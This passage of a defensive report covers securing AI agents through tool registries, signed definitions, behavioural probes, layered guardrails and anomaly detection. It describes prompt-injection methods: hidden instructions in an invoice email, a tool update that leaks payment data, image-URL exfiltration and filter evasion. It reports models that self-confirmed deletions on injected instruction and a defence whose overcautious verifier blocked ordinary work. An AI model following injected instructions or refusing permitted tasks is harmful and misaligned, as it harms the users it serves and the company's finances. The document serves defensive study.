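A publisher has to prove control of a code repository or web domain to list a server in the official MCP registry. Errico and colleagues note that the registry does not require a code review, security audit or malware scan.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions either. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers and their 72,606 version records in August 2026 and found no definitions, so the study could only compare what servers advertised about themselves. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed something silently, such as rewriting a description while keeping the same identifiers. In a change closer to a rug pull, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. A publisher that changes hosting company would look the same in this data, so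 the figure is not a count of attacks. The protocol does not alert installed clients in either case.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reports a much lower rate, with registry descriptions changing for 3.3% of servers within 30 days. The two figures are compatible because Kraishan counted several kinds of change over almost a year and left out servers with a single version. Bharti also tested whether a reviewer could save work by re-checking only the servers that had changed most. Re-checking the top 5% caught about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and roughly half of all description changes were on servers too new to have a history. He recommends storing a hash of each description, reviewing the description again whenever its hash changes, and checking the whole catalogue periodically.

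That should be manageable for one company. Bharti measured about two changed descriptions a day per 1,000 servers, which would average about 15 a year for a company that used 20 servers. The office would have to apply the same method to the tool definitions, because Bharti's data covers only the short description in the registry.

Errico and colleagues recommend a private registry that lists only servers the company has vetted. The gateway should then block any tool not on the list, including one that an approved server adds later. Without this block, almost all hosts enable new tools as soon as a server offers them.

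### The lifecycle and who authorises each step

A private registry can treat each version of a tool as a state machine, which means that the version is always in one named state and can move to another only under set conditions. The accounts office might use these:

| Transition | Required evidence | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| New to registered | Named owner, purpose, publisher, source of the code | The employee responsible for the tool |
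| Registered to reviewed | Code and dependency review, malware scan, a full reading of the descriptions | A security reviewer who did not request the tool |
| Reviewed to approved | Resolved findings, agreed permissions and limits, hash of the exact version | The head of accounts, for a payment tool |
| Approved to published | Successful tests with dummy payments, recorded reference responses, matching hash | The platform administrator |
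| Published to deprecated | A better version, an overdue review or the end of the publisher's support | The tool's owner, or an automatic rule |
| Deprecated to retired | No remaining users, cancelled credentials, archived records | The platform administrator |
| Published back to registered | A changed hash or a serious security finding | The gateway automatically, or any security reviewer |

Agents can call a tool only once it is published. Existing agents can keep using a deprecated tool for a grace period, but new agents can't connect to it. The gateway refuses all calls to a retired tool. Rule 2 would therefore have to test for "published" instead of "approved", with an exception for agents in a grace period.

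In the table, software can remove a tool from use, but only a person can put one into use, because a mistaken approval could send money to a thief, while a mistaken suspension delays some invoices. The roles are separate so that the employee who wants a tool can't approve it alone. An update is registered as a new version and goes through the process again, and the old version stays published until the new one has passed.

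### What belongs in a tool record

The evidence needs something definite to refer to. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose that a registry classify each tool and attach permissions and audit rules to it before any agent can use it. Their list of fields could produce this record for the payment tool:

| Field | Entry for the payment tool |
|---|---|
| Name and version | `schedule_payment`, version 1.4, with the hash of the package |
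| Input schema | Supplier number, amount in euros, date; no other arguments |
| Side-effect class | Moves money; hard to reverse |
| Scopes | May schedule payments to suppliers on file; may not edit supplier records |
| Limits | 50 payments a day; clerk's approval above €10,000 |
| Expected result | One payment reference, and no other outgoing message |
| Audit duties | Log the caller, the user, all arguments, the decision and the bank's reference |

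A narrow input schema makes the other fields easier to enforce. Errico and colleagues contrast a database tool that accepts any query with one that returns only the revenue for a given month. A reviewer can examine everything the second tool will do, whereas what the first does depends on the query the model writes.

The company should assign the side-effect class itself. MCP lets a server label its tools as destructive or read-only, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a "destructive" label changed nothing in 39 of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits. By default, 32 of the 41 had no human approval step for calls. An estimated 90% of destructive tools on servers in the official registry had no confirmation step of their own either.

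Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application required approval for each tool that its server had not labelled safe, the share would fall to 5.4%. But users would see prompts for 82.6% of the pairs in which the tool was harmless, up from 32.5%. A private registry can avoid this trade-off because a reviewer classifies each tool once, and the gateway then requires approval only for those with serious effects.

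The request for approval also has to reach a person. Some tools have a "confirm" argument that the model can fill in. In tests on a server with such an argument, where injected text told models to delete a record but did not mention the argument, models attempted the deletion 169 times. In 127 of those attempts, they set the argument to "true" themselves and completed the deletion.

### A registry for agents on AWS

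*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar lifecycle, built on AWS's AgentCore platform, that governs agents instead of tools. Its states are draft, approved, published, deprecated and retired, and other agents can find an agent through the registry only while it is published.

An agent moves from draft to approved after meeting minimum scores, including 0.90 each for correctness and choosing the right tools. Publication requires repeated passes and human sign-off. A fall in scores, a better version or an overdue evaluation can trigger automatic deprecation, and a serious failure sends a published agent back to draft. AWS's registry stores these states, but Kang and Wang had to add software that ties each state change to evaluation results.

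Kang and Wang tried the method on six personnel agents with mock data. Four were published. The other two, which used Amazon's Nova Pro model, passed tests with single questions but scored only 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, against a minimum of 0.70, and stayed at "approved". This result is a good argument for requiring different evidence at successive steps. The trial was too small to show how well the method works in production, and they only simulated overdue evaluations and demotions. Their results also list an agent with a correctness score of 0.80 as passing, although the stated minimum is 0.90, so a company that relies on automatic gates should test the gates as well as the agents.

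The sample record lists the agent's four tools but not their versions or hashes. A tool could therefore change while the agent stayed published, at least until the next evaluation, so tools need their own records.

### Signed definitions and renewed approval

Bhatt and colleagues designed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP, to expose imitations and changes. The publisher writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version and required permissions, then signs all of it with a private key. The agent's client checks the definition in four steps:

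1. It verifies the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. It looks for an earlier approval of the same tool. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version is new, or the version is the same but the hash of the definition has changed, it asks for approval again. If the version is older than the approved one, it follows a company policy.
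4. It stores the approved version, permissions and hash for the next comparison.

A squatter can copy a tool's name and description but can't produce the publisher's signature. The signature helps only if the client already has the right public key, so someone has to distribute those keys reliably. In another version of the design, an identity provider issues a token for each tool version and can revoke it.

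The accounts office should send the approval request to the security reviewer, because the clerk can't judge a change to a schema. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that approval requests must be designed carefully for people to use them well. They built a prototype but report no measurements of attacks stopped or time added.

ETDI is weaker against code changes that leave a tool's definition unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose publisher alters its code to upload financial documents but keeps the same name and version number. ETDI requires a new signed version when a tool's function changes, but a dishonest publisher would not issue one, and the old definition would still match its hash. ETDI can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its server accepts. That would reveal a changed interface, but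 the publisher could add the upload without changing the interface.

### Testing whether a tool still behaves the same

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a tool by its responses. When a company admits a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 valid test inputs, called probes, and stores the responses. Before an agent later uses the tool, ProbeID sends a secret random selection of the same probes. It ignores fields that always vary, such as timestamps, and scores each new response from 0 (identical to the stored one) to 1 (completely different). If the average score is too high, ProbeID rejects the tool.

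When several tools claim to be the same one, ProbeID picks the one with the smallest average difference, or picks none if the result is too close. If the genuine tool is among *N* candidates and the probes are independent, the chance of picking a wrong one is at most *δ* when the number of probes *m* satisfies

*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2*N*/*δ*),

where *γ* is the smallest gap between the genuine tool's average difference and an imitation's. With a gap of 0.5 and a 5% risk of error, 36 probes are enough for two candidates and 54 for twenty. Extra squatters therefore add little work. Subtle imitations add far more, since a gap of 0.1 between two candidates would require 877 probes.

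In a test with one genuine tool and eight imitations that copied its description, ProbeID picked the genuine tool 95.6% of the time. Methods that chose by description did about as well as random guessing, which would be right one time in nine.

Chen and colleagues also ran an agent on 16 tasks after replacing some of its tools with altered versions. With ProbeID, the number of tasks that received a wrong value from a tool fell from 15 to nine, and the total number of wrong values fell from 93 to 20. The remaining errors came from two tools whose changes no probe triggered. One of these tools worked on stored data that the probes had never created. The benchmark recorded every task as successful with or without the altered tools, so monitoring task completion alone would not have revealed the errors.

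ProbeID also detects legitimate changes. Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 real tools while holding their servers at fixed versions, and seven gave different responses. Three were weather tools that returned new content. Three others changed after a reinstall because their software allowed a range of versions of a library it used. None of the changes was evidence of an attack, but someone would have had to investigate each one and record new reference answers.

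The method can miss rare changes. In another test, replacements that altered one answer in twenty passed on 14 of 22 tools, even when ProbeID used every stored probe, because the threshold allowed for that much error. ProbeID also requires the tool to be trustworthy at the start, since it would accept harmful behaviour already present when it stored the answers.

*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) studies servers that behave honestly only until users trust them, and found six leading agents substantially vulnerable to them. A monitor on the connection to the server reduced attacks that deceived the agent. When a server stopped working, the monitor could detect the failure but not prevent it.

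### An update that adds a "notify" address

Suppose the publisher of the payment tool releases version 1.5 with an optional argument called `notify`, an email address that receives a confirmation of each payment. The tool's description includes an instruction to always fill in an address at the publisher's domain. The publisher, or someone who has taken over its account, would then receive the supplier, amount and date of every payment. An attacker could also leave the definition unchanged and alter only the code, so that it sends the same details to a fixed address.

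| Check | New `notify` argument | Changed code only |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Misses it if the publisher signed the update | Misses it |
| Hash of the approved definition, as in ETDI | Catches it | Misses it |
| Hash of the whole package, on the company's own machine | Catches it | Catches it |
| Fixed version number, on the publisher's machine | Catches it only if the publisher changes the number | Misses it if the publisher keeps the number |
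| ProbeID | Misses it if old requests still get the same replies | Misses it if the replies stay the same |
| List of permitted network addresses | Blocks email sent through an unlisted server | Blocks email sent through an unlisted server |

The new argument changes the tool's schema and description, so the definition hash no longer matches. The gateway returns the tool to "registered" and the reviewer compares the two versions. A hurried reviewer might still approve the change because payment confirmations sound useful. The reviewer could accept the feature safely by limiting `notify` to addresses at the company's own domain, a limit the office's access rules can then enforce on each call.

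If only the code changes, the definition hash still matches. The tool also returns the usual payment reference, so ProbeID finds no difference. Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect data leaks that leave a tool's responses unchanged. Probes also run the tool for real, so the office could test it only with dummy payments in a separate environment.

A hash of the complete package would catch the change, as long as the company runs the package itself and the hash covers the libraries the package depends on. Like the tool hashes in Zhou's agent credentials, it can't cover closed code on the publisher's machine. This is a strong reason for the company to insist on hosting the payment tool itself.

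### When the signed code is malicious

The main objection to signing is that a signature identifies the publisher but does not show that the code is benign. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, found that a validly signed tool can do its advertised job while leaking confidential data. Signing still exposes squatters and tampering by outsiders, but the company needs other protection against the publisher or anyone who steals the publisher's key.

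One defence is to review the code before each release goes into use. Errico and colleagues recommend automated and manual review, a full list of dependencies and a malware scan, all repeated for every update. Automated review alone is unreliable. Kraishan checked 294 warnings from his own scanner by hand and found that only 56% were correct. The scanner did well on simple patterns such as loosely specified dependencies, where 93% of its warnings were correct. For command injection, which depends on how a program later uses a piece of text, only 17% were. A person can trace that use through the code, but this takes much more work, and they may still miss something a skilled attacker has hidden.

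Isolation limits the damage from harmful code that passes review. The company can run the payment tool in a container, a restricted environment with read-only files, no access to other programs' passwords and connections only to approved addresses. This blocks the secret email if the tool needs to contact only the bank. But if the tool also sends payment notices to suppliers through the company's mail server, the company has to approve that server, and the altered tool can send the secret email through it.

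Data-flow limits control what the tool can put in such a message. Aun and colleagues run each call in disposable copies of the tool, and each copy receives only the data that its destination is allowed to see. The copy that contacts the mail server could receive the supplier's email address and invoice number but no bank details. In 153 attack runs, they detected no unauthorised disclosures. Under other defences and a reduced version of their own, disclosures occurred in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which is short compared with a model call. They designed the attacks themselves, so independent tests would be valuable.

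This protects secrets better than money. The copy that contacts the bank needs the amount and account number, and malicious code in it could replace the account number just before sending the order. Aun and colleagues' design does not address harmful commands sent to a permitted destination. The accounts office could have a separate system compare each order with the approved invoice before the bank releases the money, as long as the payment tool can't alter either record.

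## Combining several guardrails

Even if the accounts office has vetted its payment tool and written sensible rules for it, the furniture supplier's email still contains a hidden instruction. Guardrails, which inspect content and proposed actions, might catch it. All guardrails make mistakes, so companies often run several and combine the results. The benefit depends largely on whether they miss the same attacks.

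### What guardrails inspect and how they decide

A guardrail can sit at four points on the path of a tool call:

| What it inspects | Example in the accounts office |
|---|---|
| Incoming content | Search an invoice email for hidden instructions before the agent reads it |
| Tool output | Check the supplier lookup's reply, including any error message |
| Proposed action | Judge whether editing a bank account fits the request "process the new invoices" |
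| Outgoing data | Search an email to one supplier for another supplier's account number |

Guardrails also differ in how they decide. A pattern filter looks for fixed features, such as white text on a white background. A classifier learns from labelled examples and outputs a score. A judge model is a language model instructed to assess the content or action, and it can compare a proposed payment with what the clerk asked for. Pattern filters are fast and predictable, but an attacker can often avoid them by rewording. A judge model copes better with new wording, but it is slower and may read text the attacker wrote.

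An access rule determines whether the company permits an action, while a guardrail estimates whether the action or content is harmful. The office's rule 4 denies payment to any bank account that changed within the last 14 days, even if the supplier is honest. A guardrail might allow a payment to an honest supplier, but it will sometimes allow a fraudulent one too. It may also lack the information it needs, like the classifier that missed half the attacks in Kodathala's tests of aiAuthZ.

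### Four ways to combine verdicts

Suppose the office runs a pattern filter, a classifier and a judge on every payment. Each misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate payments, and their errors are independent. The office could combine their verdicts in four ways:

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one blocks | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Majority: at least two must flag the payment | 10.4% | 0.1% |
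| Weighted score: the judge counts double, and two points block | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Cascade: the judge decides only payments that the filter or classifier flags | 23.2% | 0.1% |

If any one of the three detectors can block a payment, an attack succeeds only when all three miss it, which happens in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. A legitimate payment goes through only if none of them flags it, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%. In an office with 1,000 invoices a month, that is about 59 false alarms, compared with 20 from a single detector. A clerk could probably review these, since they come to about three per working day. An agent that made 1,000 calls an hour would raise about 59 false alarms an hour and would need a different rule.

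A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms but misses 13 times as many attacks. A weighted score is more useful when some detectors are better than others, though the office needs labelled examples to set the weights. In the table, the judge can block a payment on its own, and the filter and classifier can block it together.

The cascade saves the most computing, because the judge examines only 4% of legitimate payments. The saving could be large, since in Son's kernel gateway a model took thousands of times as long as fixed rules. But this cascade misses more attacks than the judge would alone, because an attack that passes both fast checks never reaches the judge. The office could instead run the fast checks first and send the judge everything they don't block. This has the same error rates as letting any single check block a payment, but the judge must examine nearly every legitimate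 payment.

### Shared blind spots

The 0.8% figure depends on independence. Suppose all three detectors search for hidden instructions, and 10% of attacks contain none, such as an invoice with a false account number in plain black type. All three miss those attacks. To miss 20% overall, each must also miss one in nine of the rest. If their errors on the rest are independent, the share that all three miss is

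0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

This is more than 12 times the figure for independent detectors, even though each detector is as accurate as before. A fourth detector with the same blind spot would reduce misses only to 10.0%. An independent check that missed half of all attacks would reduce them to 5.1%, because it would catch half the attacks in the blind spot. The office should therefore look for a check that works differently, such as comparing the account number with one the supplier confirmed by phone, even if that check is less accurate on its own.

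Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much real guardrails overlap. Yang tested four judge models and a set of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a safety tool Yang also wrote, on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block.

| Pair | Individual misses | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
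| Patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same result:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share of attacks that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. By this measure, the three detectors with a shared blind spot are worth 1.4 independent ones. Yang's three judges from one vendor were worth about 1.5, so the example is not far-fetched. Any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the patterns with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different vendors made little difference.

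A detector's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a combination. Yang extended the patterns with a pack for cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught nothing new when added to any group of three judges, because at least one judge in the group had already caught each case.

The case for pairing patterns with a judge is still fairly tentative. Yang's data showed no overlap between the two but included too few cases to establish independence. The patterns were not written for cloud and identity actions, and they missed 52.9% of those they should have blocked. On another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

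The results also depend on whether actions referred to a human count as caught. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not. A company should use the lower figure only if someone reviews the referrals and usually gets them right.

### Seven safeguards tested together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the overlap between two safeguards that examine the same input. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

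*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Two detectors that each miss 20% would jointly miss 4% with no correlation. With a correlation of 0.43, the median for pairs of judges in Yang's stricter count, they would miss 10.9%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model produce content it should refuse. They used small models from 2023 without tools, so their exact rates are weak evidence for how a current accounts agent would perform. Any safeguard could block a prompt, and the checks that took little compute ran first. A separate classifier model provided nearly all the protection, cutting the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference.

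All seven safeguards together reduced the rate to about 2%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. They also refused 83% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 26% for the classifier alone. Tested separately, the safeguards refused only 60% between them. Some safeguards changed how the model generated its answer, and of the 100 harmless prompts, the combination refused 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. A company therefore can't learn a stack's false alarm rate by testing its parts separately.

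Correlated safeguards can still be worth combining. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the six safeguards other than the classifier together, 57% of attacks got through, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Results for the separate safeguards had suggested that only 47% would get through the combination, so the improvement was less than half of what was expected.

Guardrails may miss the same attacks because they work in similar ways or because some attacks are hard for any guardrail to recognise, and it is hard to tell which. In Yang's data, the difficulty of the attacks explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing one judge with another will help little, and the office would do better to check different facts.

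### Google's layers around Gemini

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the protection around Gemini 2.5 in its email and document products. Google first trained the model on attacks so that it would more often ignore hidden instructions. It then added five measures. When a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, they work roughly as follows:

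1. Classifiers search the emails for malicious instructions. If only some emails contain them, Gemini leaves those out. If all do, it blocks the response.
2. Gemini's software surrounds the remaining text with reminders to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the content.
3. A sanitiser refuses to load images from outside addresses and removes suspicious links from the answer.
4. For some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, Gemini asks the user to confirm.
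5. If one of these measures has stopped an attack, the user gets a notification with a link to an explanation.

The image rule guards against one way to steal data. A hidden instruction can tell a model to include an image whose web address contains private information. When the user's device loads the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server, along with the private information. The rule works even if the classifier misses the instruction.

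Only some of these measures would help against the malicious furniture invoice. The classifier might detect the hidden instruction, the reminders might keep the model from following it, and a confirmation request might alert the clerk if it covered changes to bank details. The image and link rules would not help because the attack needs neither images nor links, and the notification would come too late to block it. A company should count the layers that a particular attack must pass, which may be fewer than the product contains.

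*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google updates these defences. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of them. Engineers use these variants to retrain classifiers and revise the instructions for model-based checks. A central policy engine runs the fixed defences, such as user confirmation, link rules and limits on which tools can follow one another. Engineers can change the engine's settings faster than they can retrain a model, so they can block a new attack with a pattern-matching rule while they improve the classifier.

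Google also runs simulated attacks on whole products with and without a given defence, which is the right way to find out what that defence adds. Neither account gives the resulting attack success or false alarm rates, so customers can't tell how much each layer helps or how often the layers block legitimate work.

### VIGIL's checks before each action

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a defence that tests possible actions before the agent carries one out. Its five components handle a request like this:

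1. The intent anchor, a model that reads only the user's request, writes a plan and a set of limits.
2. The perception sanitiser rewrites tool descriptions and results, removing commands and false urgency but keeping facts.
3. The speculative reasoner proposes one or more tool calls for the next step without running them.
4. The grounding verifier checks each proposal against the limits, then judges whether the user's request requires it.
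5. If the verifier rejects a proposal, the agent tries another. A memory stores approved sequences so that later tasks need fewer checks.

For the task "process the new invoices", the anchor might permit reading emails, looking up suppliers and making payments. If the sanitiser missed the hidden instruction and the agent proposed to edit supplier 117's record, the verifier should reject the edit because it falls outside those limits. The attacker's email can't change the limits because the anchor never reads it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits may work poorly when the agent discovers new steps from what it reads. For example, a supplier might really have changed banks.

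The VIGIL paper tests the system on its own benchmark, SIREN, which has 496 tools. SIREN contains 959 attacks through tool descriptions, results and error messages, and 949 attacks through ordinary content, taken from AgentDojo. In one case, a tool offers one-click bill payment and secretly sends a 5% fee to the attacker.

| Result | Qwen3-Max, undefended | Qwen3-Max, VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, undefended | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL |
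|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks through tools | 73.8% | 8.1% | 58.9% | 12.0% |
| Successful attacks through content | 38.9% | 0.3% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Tasks completed safely during tool attacks | 16.0% | 27.5% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 79.6% | 74.5% | 65.3% | 40.8% |

VIGIL stopped most attacks, but it also made agents complete fewer ordinary tasks, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-Max's completion rate fell by about five percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a third of the tasks it had completed without the defence. Lin and colleagues attribute this to an overly cautious verifier. Even with Qwen3-Max, the agent failed or let the attacker succeed in nearly three-quarters of tasks under tool attack.

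Lin and colleagues claim that VIGIL breaks the trade-off between security and useful work, but their results only partly support this. Under content attacks, Qwen3-Max completed 59.8% of tasks with DRIFT, a rival defence that updates its rules as the agent works, and 40.6% with VIGIL. However, 14.1% of those attacks succeeded against DRIFT and only 0.3% against VIGIL. An accounts office would probably prefer VIGIL, but a company whose agent only summarises documents might not.

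They also removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. These are the results for Qwen3-Max under tool attacks:

| Component removed | Successful attacks | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 27.5% |
| Intent anchor | 15.3% | 21.6% |
| Perception sanitiser | 24.2% | 18.6% |
| Speculative reasoner | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Grounding verifier | 45.1% | 13.8% |

The verifier contributed most to security. Removing the reasoner barely changed the attack rate but cut completed tasks by two-thirds, because the agent could no longer look for an alternative after the verifier rejected its first choice. The sanitiser also mattered, so the verifier alone would not have caught everything the sanitiser removed.

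The remaining failures suggest that the guardrails miss the same kind of attack. VIGIL stopped every attack that put commands in a tool's results, but attacks using tools with falsely attractive features, such as one-click payment, still succeeded in 24.0% of cases with Qwen3-Max and 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These tools' descriptions may contain no command for the sanitiser to remove, and using one can look like a sensible way to do what the user asked. The tool review described earlier could catch the hidden fee in the code.

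### Attackers who adapt to the filters

The main objection to learned filters is that an attacker can keep rewriting an attack until it passes. If the accounts office uses a commercial classifier, a fraudster may be able to buy the same one and test thousands of emails on it before sending any. SecurityWeek reports that in tests of Gemini 2.0, attacks adapted to the defences had a higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Neither Yang's actions nor SIREN's attacks adapt to the guardrails under test, so both sets of results may overstate how well the guardrails would stop a determined attacker.

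Alotaibi and Ahmed show that a filter's performance can vary greatly with the attack. One of their filters flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability. It blocked every prompt with a suffix of optimised gibberish but none of 100 fluent attack prompts. Their best classifier let through 3% of attacks from one adaptive method and 19% from another, even though the second method did only a thirtieth as much searching.

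Attacks that get past a detector can still be effective. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested attacks disguised by methods such as emoji substitution, encoding and translation. Of the attacks that two production detectors missed, 39% to 44% succeeded against the target models, about the same rate as for those they caught. The detectors missed 53% to 68% of all successful attacks.

Defenders of filters reply that filters still reduce the load on stricter layers. Many attackers send the same crude email to thousands of companies and never adapt it. If 50 malicious emails arrive in a month and a filter removes 80%, only 10 reach the access rules and the clerk. Google adds that layers make attacks more expensive and push attackers towards methods that are easier to identify. A blocked email is also a warning that may prompt the office to check other recent messages about the same supplier.

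The reduction may be much smaller against unfamiliar attacks. The detectors in *Confidently Wrong* would have stopped only about a third to a half of the successful attacks before they reached the stricter layers. False alarms also add to the load. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of 1,000 invoices a month gives the clerk 20 extra cases, which cancels part of the benefit if she has to review each one.

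The reply is convincing as long as the stricter layers would still work without the filter. The office could use a classifier to quarantine obvious fraud, but the classifier's good record would not justify raising the €10,000 approval limit or dropping rule 4. An attacker who has found wording that passes the classifier can use it on every invoice, and rule 4 would then have to stop the payments.

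## Detecting anomalous agent behaviour

If a malicious email passes every filter, the agent's next actions may still reveal the attack. Anomaly detection compares an agent's actions with a baseline, a record of its normal behaviour, and flags departures. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes it as treating everything unusual for a user or computer as suspect. The alternative, signature detection, searches for behaviour already identified as undesirable. Anomaly detection can therefore catch new attacks and misuse of legitimate access that no rule anticipated.

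An anomaly detector measures only how far an agent's behaviour is from its baseline, so a person or another control has to decide whether a departure matters. It may flag harmless behaviour. If a clerk clears a backlog before a holiday, for example, an accounts agent might schedule 200 payments in an afternoon instead of its usual 50 a day. Harmful behaviour can also look normal, since an invoice for chairs that nobody ordered leads the agent through the same steps as a genuine one.

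### What to record

A monitor for the accounts agent could keep five kinds of record:

| Record | Normal behaviour | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool sequence | Read email, look up supplier, schedule payment | Edit a supplier's record before the payment |
| Arguments | Account numbers already on file | A new account number |
| Data volume | One supplier record per invoice | 400 supplier records in an hour |
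| Destination | The bank and the company's mail server | An unknown web address |
| Timing | A burst of calls after the clerk's request | Payments with no recent request |

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports that the arguments and replies in tool calls matter most for detecting attacks. Zavrak trained detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used only tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of replies scored 0.64. Given the text of the arguments and replies, the same type of detector scored 0.92 and a simpler type scored 0.975. A company that keeps this text out of its logs for privacy therefore loses most of its ability to detect attacks.

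The high scores call for some caution. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned that model's style. Zavrak also found that testing on tasks already used in training raised the score from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector could memorise which tools each task used. A buyer should ask whether a vendor tested its detector on new tasks.

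Attacks that changed only a tool's arguments were the hardest to find. One detector caught 37% of them, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and replies. The fraud against the furniture supplier depends on changing one argument, the account number.

### Why baselines for people fit agents poorly

Companies already monitor staff for unusual login times, locations and file access. For an agent, it may be normal to work all night from the same data centre and make hundreds of calls in a minute. Its workload depends on what people ask it to do, and if it serves several users, an average across them may not describe any of them well. Switching to a new model can also suddenly change the agent's behaviour.

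Huang and colleagues observe in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* that programmed objectives make agents more predictable than people in some respects, but also allow more sophisticated evasion. Behaviour alone may not establish that a program is an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recommends combining what a program does on a machine with evidence that it connects to a model service. The connection is not enough by itself, because an ordinary chat program also makes it. For a company's approved agents, this is a reason to keep a baseline of normal behaviour for each agent's credential and, where possible, for each user the agent acts for.

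*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) adds that older monitoring tools work from past events, whereas an agent often receives the attacker's plan as text before it acts. A malicious invoice, for example, is in the agent's input before any payment appears in the log. A monitor that reads the input can therefore warn earlier, but it has to interpret text written by the attacker.

### Thresholds over a sliding window

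The simplest detector counts something over a recent period, such as the last hour, and moves the period forward with each call. It raises an alert when

*x* > *μ* + *kσ*,

where *x* is the current count, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation for periods of that length in the baseline, and *k* sets the sensitivity. If the agent normally edits two supplier records a day with a standard deviation of one, and *k* is 3, the sixth edit in a day raises an alert. This would expose an attacker who redirects 40 suppliers' payments at once. It would miss the furniture fraud, which needs one edit.

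In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested several detectors in a simulated company with 200 employees, about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. The simulation covers people, services and running code, not language-model agents, but the detection methods are the same. Baselines that flagged new pairings and unusual volumes found 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only ten false alarms a day, the same baselines found 7%.

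The baseline also has to be specific. Some data thefts that appeared in only one log went undetected until Canale kept a separate volume baseline for each account, database table and hour, which caught 29 of 39. An agent that reads ten times its normal amount would probably go unnoticed against a company-wide average.

### Models of likely action sequences

A sequence model estimates which action is likely to come next. Canale's version flagged any event that was unlikely to follow the previous two. It detected 58% of attacks but raised 14,000 false alarms a day, because legitimate actions often occur in an uncommon order. AgentGuardian's learned graph has a similar weakness because it blocks every path it has not recorded.

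Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system originally called Pro2Guard, estimate the chance that an agent will reach a specific danger. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has five steps:

1. An expert defines the unsafe state: stove on, robot outside the kitchen, time limit exceeded.
2. The software describes each moment by yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as "the stove is on". Each possible combination of answers is a state.
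3. It records runs of the agent and counts the moves between states. In 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off", the next state had the stove on, which gives a probability of about 17%.
4. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of never reaching the unsafe state from the current one.
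5. If that probability is below a threshold *θ*, the monitor intervenes. With *θ* = 0.9 and a calculated probability of 0.86, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt. It can also be set to stop the agent.

Recorded runs may not include every possible move, so Wang and colleagues add one to each count. The estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* becomes

(*nᵢⱼ* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + *kᵢ*),

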